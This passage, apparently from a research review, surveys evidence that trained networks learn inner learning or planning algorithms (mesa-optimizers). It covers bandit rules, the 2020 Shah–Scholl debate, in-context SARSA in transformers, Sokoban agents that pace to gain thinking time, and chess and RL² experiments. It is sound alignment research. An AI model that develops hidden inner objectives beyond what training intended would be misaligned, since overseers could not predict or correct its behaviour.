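| Value learning, α = 0.5 | Switches (estimate 0.4375) | Switches (estimate 0.121) |
| Value learning, α = 0.1 | Stays (estimate 0.5355) | Switches (estimate 0.490) |

In the first record, the fast value learner gives the latest loss so much weight that its estimate falls below the untried arm's 0.5. The slow learner's estimate falls below 0.5 only after three losses. Bayesian updating uses only the count of each outcome, not the order.

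Neither record distinguishes win-stay, lose-shift from value learning with α = 0.5. No record from a single arm could, because with this α one loss always brings the estimate below 0.5. To distinguish them, an experimenter could supply a loss on the right arm, followed by a win and a loss on the left. The value learner's estimates are then 0.375 for the left arm and 0.25 for the right, so it stays on the left, while win-stay, lose-shift moves right. A researcher has to choose such tests based on which algorithms they want to distinguish.

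Outer training only weakly favors the best of these procedures. Over ten pulls, the average reward is 5 for a network without memory, 7.88 for win-stay, lose-shift, and 8.38 for Bayesian updating. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore achieves about 85% of the possible gain over a network without memory, while remembering only its last action and whether that action was rewarded. The argument from memory implies that a well-trained network will probably learn within a task, but it gives much less evidence about which procedure the network will use.

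### What a saved state adds

Memory also gives an inner algorithm more computing time because a network can carry its partial results forward, as Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019. For example, a recurrent network with ten layers can run a chain of calculations up to 1,000 layers long over 100 steps. Keeping state across episodes would give an inner algorithm even more time, since it could continue its work from one episode to the next. Hubinger and colleagues treated such networks as hypothetical, although Duan and colleagues at OpenAI had already trained a recurrent network that kept its hidden state across episodes.

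A network with a context window has no hidden state of this kind, but it can reread its history. In 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared to learn from examples in its prompt, people debated whether lacking a hidden state was a limitation. One commenter argued that there was no real difference, because a hidden state is just a compressed function of the history, and a large enough network that sees the full history can recompute it whenever needed.

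Another commenter replied with a game that relies on a one-way function f, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Player A secretly writes down a string of bits. Player B then announces a string y, and later a string z. If f(z) doesn't equal y, player A gets the full reward. If it does, A's reward is the fraction of A's bits that match z.

Player B needs an unpredictable z, since otherwise A could write it down in advance. So B should pick z at random, announce y = f(z), and then announce z. A recurrent network can do this by keeping z in its hidden state between the two announcements. A network with only the history as input would have to invert f to recover z from y.

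The game's proposer soon withdrew the objection. If the random bits that B uses to choose z are part of the input, they are also in the history, and the network can use them to calculate z again. A standard recurrent network is deterministic, so it would also need an outside source of random bits. The game shows only that a history has to include every random choice that matters later.

Using a full history can still take a lot of computation. A recurrent bandit player updates k with one addition per pull, while a player that recounted its whole record before every pull would do about 500,000 additions over 1,000 pulls. Some networks may also be limited in what they can compute from a history at all. Keiblinger (2025), of the company Prime Intellect, cites proofs that architectures whose calculations can all run in parallel cannot represent certain classes of problems, and conjectures that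 beyond some critical length of time, such networks fail to combine their inputs correctly.

This limit doesn't affect the bandit, because a network can count the wins in separate stretches of the history and add up the totals. It matters for tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before, though a language model can partly get around it by writing out intermediate results.

### The dispute of 2020

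Much of this reasoning came out of an argument about experiments at DeepMind. Researchers there had trained a recurrent network on series of related tasks and found that it kept improving after they froze its weights. Adam Scholl thought a second learning algorithm had emerged spontaneously. The researchers had not set out to build one, and they thought three general conditions were enough to produce it: a memory, outer training by reinforcement learning and a series of related tasks. Scholl took the result as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimizers, and found it alarming.

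Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic theory predicts this result. The best policy for a bandit has to keep track of past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies. A network that remembers which arm gave a reward is conditioning on its observations, just as a network that plays the video game Pong responds to where the ball is. Shah accepted calling the result a learned learning algorithm, but objected to treating it as a reason to change one's mind, particularly about search, because the experiments measured the policy's behaviour and many different internal procedures could have produced it.

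Scholl answered that related work at OpenAI included a network that learned its way around new mazes, and that it was hard to imagine how a network could find the exits quickly without doing something people could reasonably describe as searching. Shah responded that if "search" is that broad, every generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment could give us more reason to expect mesa-optimizers.

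The bandit example supports Shah on the main point. Because the reward is 0.18 + 0.64q, training favors within-task learning, and win-stay, lose-shift gets most of the benefit without search. But this kind of theory describes the best policy and assumes that training will come close to it. An experiment that confirms this for a real network on a harder task therefore adds evidence, even if most specialists would have predicted the result.

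Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on mesa-optimizers, agreed with Shah that the result was neither new nor evidence about the network's internal structure. He also offered a more general argument for within-task learning. Suppose that every reasonably fast algorithm that comes close to the optimal policy must perform some operation f. Gradient descent can't perform f for the network, because it receives the new information only after the network has acted, so the network must perform f itself.

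In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, argued that the timing of weight updates couldn't be the fundamental reason. An engineer can update the weights after every observation, and Mikulik expected that a recurrent network trained this way on bandits would still learn to learn. Mikulik preferred an explanation based on how the information has to change. Gradient descent moves the weights in small local steps, which may be a poor way to track which arm is giving rewards, while a recurrent network can make any change to the record in its activations in a single step.

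Mikulik noted that Hubinger's argument also has to rule out a lookup table that outer training filled in beforehand. In the two-armed bandit, such a table could list the best action for every possible record of ten pulls. It would behave exactly like a Bayesian learner without ever calculating a belief. With longer records, the table soon becomes too large to store, so training again favors a network that computes the answer.

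Hubinger's last example was language modelling, where a network must infer from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. Mikulik accepted that this is learning in the everyday sense, but doubted that it requires an inner reinforcement learning algorithm. Such an algorithm learns from rewards, so it can't learn from a prompt that contains none.

### Search, control and recognising the task

In *Selection vs Control*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski had already proposed that people were using the word "optimizer" for two different things. Selection evaluates many options and keeps the best. Control steers towards a result without trying out the alternatives, as a heat-seeking missile does. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer covers selection and explicitly leaves out control.

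A network that plays win-stay, lose-shift is a controller. It responds to a loss about as simply as a thermostat responds to cold, and it never compares strategies. Demski accepted that inner control might seem less worrying than inner search for this reason, but thought that a learned reinforcement learning algorithm was a strong counterexample. Such an algorithm can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour that nobody trained, even if it never lists its options. It could also build and use a model of its environment when the outer algorithm does neither. So finding no search inside a network doesn't show that the network will behave only in familiar ways.

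Demski also questioned whether improvement with frozen weights should always be called learning. There is no obvious point where prediction becomes learning. A network might predict the weather in a place where rain always lasts two days. After one rainy day it predicts another, and few people would call that learning. If each extra day of rain instead makes more rain more likely, the network's predictions on rainy days improve as it sees more of them. If the patterns also keep changing, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes comes in long streaks, a good predictor has to adapt so widely that it starts to look like a general learning algorithm.

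A network may also only identify which of several familiar tasks it is in. In the two-armed bandit, for example, there are only two possible tasks, both of which appeared in training, and k measures the evidence for one against the other. Even the Bayes-optimal policy learns only which task it is in.

The difference appears on tasks that training did not include. Suppose the arms give reward with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, and the network starts on the 0.8 arm. If it still updates k as before, it will treat each win as strong evidence that the other arm is bad, so it will usually stay on the 0.8 arm permanently. A more general learner would eventually try the other arm often enough to discover that it gives reward more often. Since outer training rewards only performance on the training tasks, it can favour the specialised procedure, which is faster on those tasks because it assumes so much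 about them.

### How attention can compute a learning update

The arguments so far concern what training rewards, but they don't show whether a given kind of network can carry out a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Researchers have shown that transformers can, by writing down weights and proving that a network with those weights performs the algorithm.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) builds on earlier constructions for supervised learning, in which transformers perform gradient descent or least-squares fitting on examples in their input. Liang and Lai credit Wang and colleagues (2025) with a first step in reinforcement learning, a construction in which one attention layer estimates values by temporal-difference learning. That layer outputs only the value of one queried state under a fixed policy,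 so it can evaluate the policy but not improve it.

To get improvement, Liang and Lai turn to SARSA, a standard algorithm that applies temporal-difference learning to actions. (The name lists what it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action.) A list of features φ describes each pair of state and action, and the estimated value of the pair is w·φ, where w is a list of adjustable numbers. After n steps, the algorithm computes a temporal-difference error for each step and corrects w:

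δᵢ = rᵢ₊₁ + γw·φᵢ₊₁ − w·φᵢ

w ← w + (α/n) Σ δᵢφᵢ

The transformer's input is a table with one column for each step and one extra column at the end. A step's column contains φᵢ, γφᵢ₊₁ and the reward. The last column contains the number 1 and the current w. An attention layer works by giving each column a score, which sets how much that column contributes to the output. With the weights that Liang and Lai choose, the score of a step's column is

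(φᵢ, γφᵢ₊₁, rᵢ₊₁) · (−w, w, 1) = δᵢ

The attention score equals the temporal-difference error. The rest of the layer multiplies each score by αφᵢ, averages the results over the n steps, and adds the average to the w in the last column. One pass through the layer therefore performs one SARSA update.

In the two-door example from the beginning, suppose one feature represents going through the right door and another represents the single action available in the far room, with w = (0, 5), γ = 1 and α = 0.1. The agent goes through the right door and receives no reward. The column for that step gets a score of 0 + 5 − 0 = 5, and the layer adds 0.1 × 5 to the first number, so w becomes (0.5, 5). If the new w goes back into the input and the agent repeats the trip, the score is 4.5 and the door's value rises to 0.95. The layer makes the same corrections as the lookup table, without changing the transformer's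 weights.

Even within this one algorithm, behaviour can depend on whether the layer receives outcomes one at a time or in a batch. With γ = 0, the layer performs the value learning of the bandit example. Both cases here use α = 0.5, a starting estimate of 0.5 and the record win, win, loss. If the layer receives the outcomes one at a time, its estimate ends at 0.4375 and the player switches arms. If it receives them as a single batch, all three errors use the starting estimate, so the new estimate is about 0.583 and the player stays.

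Liang and Lai give a similar construction for actor-critic algorithms, which adjust two sets of numbers. The critic's numbers estimate values, as before, and the actor's are preferences λ that determine the probability of each action. The same error δ corrects both, so an action becomes more likely when the outcome is better than the critic predicted. Suppose two actions start with equal probability and the agent takes one of them, with δ = 1 and α = 0.1. The preference for that action rises by 0.05 and the preference for the other falls by 0.05, which raises the chosen action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.525.

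These constructions are simpler than transformers used in practice. They use linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. This matters because a temporal-difference error often has to be negative. The transformer outputs an updated w instead of an action, and code outside it uses w to choose actions, collects a new record and puts both back into the input. The designers wrote this loop and gave the values a labelled place, whereas a policy trained on reward alone would have to learn its own way of storing them.

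### Whether training finds these weights

Training may never reach suitable weights, even if they exist. According to Liang and Lai, earlier proofs showed only that training would, on average, keep weights in the right form if they already had it. Liang and Lai's main theorem concerns how weights that start in a different form reach the right one.

They train the transformer to imitate a teacher. The procedure draws a random environment, runs a policy in it for n steps and calculates the correct SARSA update. It then changes the transformer's weights to reduce the squared distance between the transformer's output and the teacher's:

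L = E[½‖w_transformer − w_SARSA‖²]

The best weights form a curve instead of a single point, because doubling the weights that produce the scores and halving the weights that multiply them doesn't change the output. Liang and Lai prove that if training starts close enough to this curve, the weights converge exponentially fast to a point on it. They prove the same for actor-critic, and describe these as the first convergence guarantees for in-context reinforcement learning.

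The proof requires the training environments to vary enough that any error in the weights affects the loss, so the values w and the recorded steps must vary in every direction. Features and rewards must also be bounded, and errors in different parts of the layer must not cancel out. Liang and Lai consider these conditions mild, and random features, random rewards and some random exploration would generally satisfy them. The conditions play the same role as the variety of tasks in the argument from memory, since a transformer trained on only one environment could match the teacher there without learning the general rule.

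The theorem also assumes that training steps are infinitely small, that training averages over all possible data, and that certain blocks of weights start at exactly zero. Experiments suggest that the result doesn't depend entirely on these assumptions. When Liang and Lai trained transformers on small, randomly generated environments, the weights took on the predicted structure. In new environments, the transformers' updates closely tracked the teacher's and brought policies close to the best possible returns.

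The larger gap is between imitating a teacher and discovering an algorithm. Here the loss compares each number in the transformer's output with the SARSA update, so it penalizes any other learning rule. Training on reward compares only returns, and in the ten-pull bandit the returns of Bayesian updating and win-stay, lose-shift differ by half a point. The convergence proof therefore makes it more plausible that a transformer could learn to implement SARSA, but gives little reason to expect SARSA in particular from a network that wasn't trained to imitate it.

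## Behavioural tests for planning in agents trained without a planner

Theory doesn't settle whether training on reward alone will produce a planner, but researchers can train an agent and test whether it behaves like one. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind did this without examining the agent's internal workings. They tested whether it could handle new arrangements of a problem, learn from relatively few examples, and do better when given more computing time, as they would expect of any planner.

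Their main test was Sokoban. In their version, an agent on a 10×10 grid has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A program generated the levels, so the researchers could test the agent on levels it had never seen.

### The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

Their network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its memory and what to overwrite. In a ConvLSTM, that memory has the same layout as the board. Each square has its own set of numbers, which the network updates using the numbers on neighbouring squares.

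The version that worked best across tasks, DRC(3,3), has three ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. If iₜ is the encoded picture of the board and f is one tick, the memory s changes like this at each move:

sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Each of the three layers has its own weights, which it reuses at every tick. With three ticks per move, the network performs nine layer updates before acting, and it carries the results into the next move. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, which lets some information cross the grid quickly. The design includes no model of Sokoban and no procedure for trying out moves.

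Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with ordinary networks and with three architectures whose structure imitates a planning method. They trained all of these networks on the easiest set of levels.

| Network | Planning method it imitates | Test levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | None | 14% | 96% |
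| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulating possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid layout | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree search | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

DRC agents also outperform MuZero in Sokoban, according to Bush and colleagues. But a high score on these levels is weak evidence of planning. The ResNet solved 96% of them with no memory between moves. Guez and colleagues erased the memory of a one-layer, one-tick DRC before every move, and it still solved about 95% of the easy levels. They used that agent to build a harder "medium" set, keeping only levels it failed ten times.

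Training on fewer levels tests how much the networks rely on memorised ones. With 10,000 training levels instead of 900,000, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, and the smaller DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. When agents trained on levels with four boxes were tested on levels with seven, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%, compared with a reported loss of 34% for I2A.

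These results rule out a lookup table of solved levels but not good heuristics. Avoiding corners, for example, helps just as much with seven boxes as with four.

### Extra time to think

The third test is more informative. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Neither the board nor the weights changed, so any improvement had to come from extra computation. DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while the LSTM without a grid layout didn't improve.

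Taufeeque and colleagues trained and released their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters. Showing it the first observation for six extra steps raised its solve rate by 4.7%. Beyond 16 steps, the benefit shrank slightly.

The agent solved some levels with six steps of thinking but not with none. On these levels, without the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. This earned an immediate reward of 1 but could block the way for the other boxes. Extra time seems to help largely by preventing such greedy mistakes.

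Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. On medium levels it later declined slowly, perhaps because the agent was getting better at deciding for itself when to think.

### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent found a way to get extra time without help. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching any boxes and ended up where it started, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, mostly near the beginning. The median cycle began at step 4, according to the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues.

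Pacing could easily increase the agent's expected return. Finishing a level earns 10, each box on a target earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. Suppose the agent either solves a four-box level in 30 steps, or gets three boxes into place and then wanders until the 120-step limit. Without discounting, the return is 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 for success and 3 − 12 = −9 for failure, a difference of 20. Six steps of pacing subtract 0.6, so they increase the expected return if they raise the chance of success by more than 0.6/20, or 3 percentage points.

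To test whether the agent paces to gain computing time, Taufeeque and colleagues let it compute before moving. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles that would have begun in the first five steps. In another test, when the agent was about to walk a cycle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, its next 30 or more moves were the same as they would have been after the cycle. The median solution is about 30 moves long, so in these levels the agent needed only the extra time.

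Finally, they trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents stood still, while the total time spent on cycles and standing still stayed roughly constant. This suggests that agents use cycles to wait, since a smaller penalty for waiting shouldn't reduce aimless wandering. Some cycles remained, and these may be accidental.

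These experiments are good evidence that training taught the agent to delay when it needed more computation, but they don't show what it computes while it waits.

### Chess in a single pass

Chess networks provide a different test, because some play well without an explicit search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how good each move is. The training data came from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which evaluated 15.3 billion moves by searching through possible continuations for 50 milliseconds each. The trained network scores each legal move once, without examining replies, and plays the move with the highest score.

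Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points. If one player is rated d points above another, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 0.64 per game. On the website Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. In a tournament, the network was also rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data was rated 2711. That 412-point gap gives the network an expected score of about 0.09 per game against Stockfish.

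These results include a little help from Stockfish. The network has no memory of its previous moves, so in a winning position it could switch between different ways of winning and never finish the game. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win.

Stronger networks have followed. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network to predict the moves favoured by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a network with tree search. In a tournament that fixed the older network's rating at 2299, the new network reached 2374 when it picked each move in a single pass, using about 1/56 of the older network's computation per move. It reached 2466 when it instead evaluated the position after each legal move.

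The strongest single-pass result so far comes from *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026). They trained the Chessformer network further on games against itself, with no search in training or play. The best version gained 17 ± 8 Elo points, though part of that gain may be luck, since they picked the best of many versions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also reports a small in-person test, in which the original network won all five games against one player rated above 2100.

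### What playing strength implies

Strong chess play shows that a network can generalise. Almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, so no network could play this well by recalling stored positions. A strong network must compute something closely related to what will happen later in the game.

The chess networks could still be using a very good set of heuristics. Both learned from the output of search programs, which had already worked out the consequences of moves. Stockfish used the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing time to produce the evaluations that Ruoss and colleagues trained on. A network can learn many of the regularities in such evaluations without learning the procedure that produced them. The DRC is a better test in this respect, because it learned from reward and had no planner to copy.

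Ratings are also unreliable. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the Ruoss network at 2505 in games against Stockfish, about 200 points above its earlier tournament rating. A version half the size, which had been weaker in the original tournament, scored 2584. Skill at chess puzzles can't replace ratings as a measure of playing strength either. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the Chessformer network on puzzle solutions alone, its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points.

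Networks like these still perform much better with a large explicit search, so a single pass doesn't replace one. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network rose from 1658 points without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move.

Puzzles of increasing depth indicate more directly how far ahead a network's choices are reliable. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Chessformer network on positions where one side can force checkmate in a given number of moves. The network solved a position only if each of its moves preserved the forced mate.

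| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The last column divides each success rate by the rate for puzzles one move shorter. This ratio estimates how often the network finds the first move, assuming that the puzzle left after a correct first move is about as hard as a typical one of that length. By this estimate, the network gets worse at choosing the first move as the mate gets further away. A network that looks ahead a limited distance would be expected to show this decline, but so would one that recognises patterns, since patterns for distant mates are more varied and harder to learn. The success rates therefore don't show whether the network looks ahead, but other researchers have found evidence of look-ahead inside chess networks.

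### Better features or better plans?

The main objection to the Sokoban evidence is that extra ticks may only give the network a better description of the current position. On this view, a DRC with more time resembles a deeper network, which extracts more complex features from the board and uses a fixed rule to turn them into a move, without comparing plans.

Suppose each square stores its walking distance to the nearest target. Targets start at 0 and all other squares start at a very large number. In each round, every open square except the targets replaces its number with one more than the smallest number next to it. A square six steps from the nearest target gets the right value after six rounds. If an agent on that square has to move after three rounds, it can't yet tell from the nearby numbers which way to go. With three more rounds, it can take a shortest route to the target, even though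 the network never listed or scored any routes.

A DRC could well work like this. Each layer combines information from adjacent squares, so detailed information can travel about nine squares per move, but a path around the walls can be much longer. The same mechanism could detect that a box can no longer reach a target. It would explain why thinking time helps and why the benefit levels off. It would also explain the pacing, since training rewards a useful delay whatever the network computes during it.

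Some of Guez and colleagues' results fit this account. They built another DRC with nine different layers and a single tick, so it did as many rounds of updating per move as DRC(3,3) without repeating any layer. It learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Strong play therefore does not require repeating layers within a move, though both networks could continue a calculation from one move to the next.

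The objection is partly about definitions, because distances to a target do predict what walking will achieve, and repeatedly moving to a square with a smaller distance produces a route. The difference is clearer with boxes, because pushing one box changes where the others can go. A separate distance map for each box therefore isn't enough when the order of pushes matters. A network that solves such levels needs either a way to work out how the board will change or many features that substitute for it.

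Varying the length of a solution and the number of alternative routes independently could separate the two accounts. Lengthening a corridor adds steps but no decisions, so it should increase the thinking time needed to spread information across the board. Adding plausible but wrong routes should have more effect on a network that compares plans. Taufeeque and colleagues provide part of this evidence. They found that levels that needed more thinking time had longer solutions, but the time needed didn't track the number of positions that the search algorithm A* had to examine. This counts against the network using a search like A*, though a network with different heuristics would examine different positions.

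Another test is how the agent handles dead ends. Thinking time prevents early pushes that lock a level, so it improves decisions whose consequences appear only later. Once a level is locked, the agent also tends to walk in circles until time runs out, which suggests that it can recognise a dead end after reaching one. A good feature detector could do both without planning. It would have more trouble with levels where each push looks safe on its own but an unfamiliar combination of pushes locks the level. The standard test levels mix such cases with easier ones.

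Tests on larger boards have produced mixed results. The original network accepts only a 10×10 grid, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage with small probes that read the next move from the network's activations. Without further training of the recurrent core, the modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, including some with three to four times the area and number of boxes seen in training. The core had therefore learned something that was not tied to one board size, but rules that use neighbouring squares would also transfer. On long zig-zag levels that require no real choices, the agent solved every grid size up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, regardless of how much computation time it had. An ideal search or an ideal distance map would also work on the larger grids.

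*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) trained a single-pass network on Stockfish's preferred moves, leaving out positions with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens. On positions with extra pieces, the network still made legal moves 97% of the time, but it matched Stockfish's first choice in only 30% of these positions, compared with 56% of ordinary ones.

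They also entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in normal chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a version of Stockfish adapted for chess variants. Explicit search carried over to the new games better than the network's learned strategy did. This suggests much of the network's strength depended on familiar patterns, although a network that searched internally could also fail if it misjudged unfamiliar positions.

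The Sokoban agent's behaviour is therefore compatible with several internal procedures, including one that builds and revises a single plan. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier thought search likely, but in a 2025 version of their paper they concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not generate several plans and choose the best. They based this change on plans decoded from the network's activations and on the circuits described in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, not on new tests of how well it plays. Their later conference slides nevertheless call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

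## Behavioural tests of networks that learn new tasks with fixed weights

Researchers can test for learned reinforcement learning fairly directly by freezing a trained network's weights, giving it an unfamiliar task, and checking whether its rewards rise as it gains experience. In 2016, two groups independently trained recurrent networks that improved in this way, and others later got the same effect from transformers trained quite differently. These experiments leave little doubt that a network can learn from reward while its weights stay fixed. It is much harder to tell from behaviour which procedure the network uses, or how far beyond the training tasks that procedure works.

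### The recipe of 2016

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained recurrent networks in the set-up that the argument from memory assumes: many related tasks, with the last action and reward as part of the input. If xₜ is the current observation, h the hidden state and θ the weights, each step works as follows:

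hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁; θ)

aₜ ~ π(hₜ; θ)

In Duan and colleagues' version, each task lasts for n episodes. The network also receives a flag when an episode ends, but its hidden state carries over into the next one and resets only when a new task begins. Outer training maximises the expected reward over the whole task:

J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]

The sum runs from the first step of the first episode to the last step of the nth, and E averages over tasks and over the randomness within each task. A network can therefore gain by exploring in the first episode if what it finds raises its reward in later episodes. Wang and colleagues call the whole task an episode and divide it into trials, but their objective has the same form. Both groups used standard model-free training.

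### Bandits and mazes

Duan and colleagues first tested their network on bandits with payout rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, and compared it with hand-designed bandit algorithms. The greedy rule pulls the arm with the best record so far, and UCB1 adds a bonus for rarely tried arms. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate, updates it after each pull, draws a rate from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index scores each arm by its long-run value, including the value of learning more about it, and is optimal for an endless game with discounted rewards. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

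| Game | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 arms, 500 pulls | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With ten pulls, even the greedy rule comes close to the best score, so short games are a poor test of exploration. In the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network achieved about 88% of the Gittins index's gain over random play. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent a better algorithm than the one outer reinforcement learning had found.

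Wang and colleagues used a smaller network, with 48 hidden units. In two-armed bandit games of 100 pulls, it beat UCB and Thompson sampling but not the Gittins index. These results average the best five of 100 training set-ups, so a typical run would do worse. When they withheld the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance, as it should if the network was learning from reward.

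To do well in another of their bandits, a player must give up immediate reward for information. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives at most 1, but the amount identifies the best arm. Over a game of five pulls, trying the ten arms in turn and staying with the best one if it turns up yields 11 on average, while starting with the informative arm yields 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. The trained network pulled the informative arm first and then the best arm every time.

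Wang and colleagues also investigated which learning rule their network used. They trained it on two-armed bandits whose odds changed slowly in some games and quickly in others, then fitted the value-learning rule to the network's choices. The best-fitting step size α was higher in the fast-changing games, so the network gave recent outcomes more weight when old ones were less relevant. The fit improved when the model allowed for unexplained choices, which suggests that the network's algorithm was not exactly value learning.

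In Duan and colleagues' hardest test, the network had to find a target in a maze using only first-person images. They trained it on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and tested it on 1,000 others. When the network reached the target, it took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. On larger mazes than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. The network sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched again, and on the small mazes it took slightly longer in episodes three to five than in episode two. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights.

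### The two-step task

A network can learn to return to a remembered target without planning. To test for planning, Wang and colleagues adapted the two-step task, which neuroscientists developed to distinguish planning from habit in people and animals. Each trial starts in state S₁, with a choice between actions a₁ and a₂. Action a₁ leads to state S₂ with probability 0.75, a common transition, and to S₃ with probability 0.25, a rare one. Action a₂ reverses these probabilities. One of these two end states gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. A coin toss at the start of each task decides which state has the higher reward probability, and the network then plays ten trials.

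Suppose a player picks a₁, lands in S₃ by a rare transition and gets a reward. A model-free learner raises the score of a₁, the action that preceded the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat it. A model-based learner credits the reward to S₃. If it started with no opinion about which end state was good, it now believes with probability 0.9 that S₃ is. It therefore expects 0.82 from S₃ and 0.18 from S₂, and it works out what each action is worth:

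a₁: 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.34

a₂: 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66

So it switches to a₂, even though a₁ has just led to a reward. The two kinds of learner differ only after rare transitions:

| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
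| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

The network's choices matched the model-based pattern, although a model-free algorithm had trained its weights. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from the network's input, performance again fell to chance.

The exact probabilities matter in this experiment. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, showed that planning yields no more reward than habit in the original task, where common transitions have a probability of 0.7 and reward probabilities drift between 0.25 and 0.75. Training on reward would therefore not favour a planner there. Wang and colleagues' more extreme probabilities do favour planning, but they also reward shortcuts.

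### How a habit can look like a plan

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) had already shown in simulations that players who never predict the consequences of an action can produce the model-based pattern. One simulated player uses the last outcome as a cue and looks up the next action in a table. For Wang and colleagues' task, the table would have four entries: choose a₁ after a reward in S₂ or a failure in S₃, and choose a₂ after a failure in S₂ or a reward in S₃. These entries reproduce the whole model-based column. From the second trial on, a player using the table picks the better action 90% of the time and earns 0.66 per trial. A player who knew the good state would earn 0.70, while one using win-stay, lose-shift settles at 0.58. Outer training therefore gives a network a strong incentive to learn the table but only a weak incentive to improve on it.

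Another of Akam and colleagues' players infers which end state is currently the good one and follows a fixed habit for each possibility. In Wang and colleagues' task, the player needs only the count k from the two-armed bandit to make this inference. It adds one to k after a reward in S₂ or a failure in S₃, subtracts one after the opposite outcomes, and chooses a₁ whenever k is positive. This is the best possible policy for the task, and a planner that knew all the odds would make the same choices, so the two can't be distinguished by their choices alone.

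The shortcut works because a₁ usually led to S₂ in every task, so outer training could build that fact into the weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suspected that their network used the shortcut. Researchers could make the test harder by also randomising which action usually leads to which state. The four-entry table would then fail, though a network with two running counts and a larger table might still succeed.

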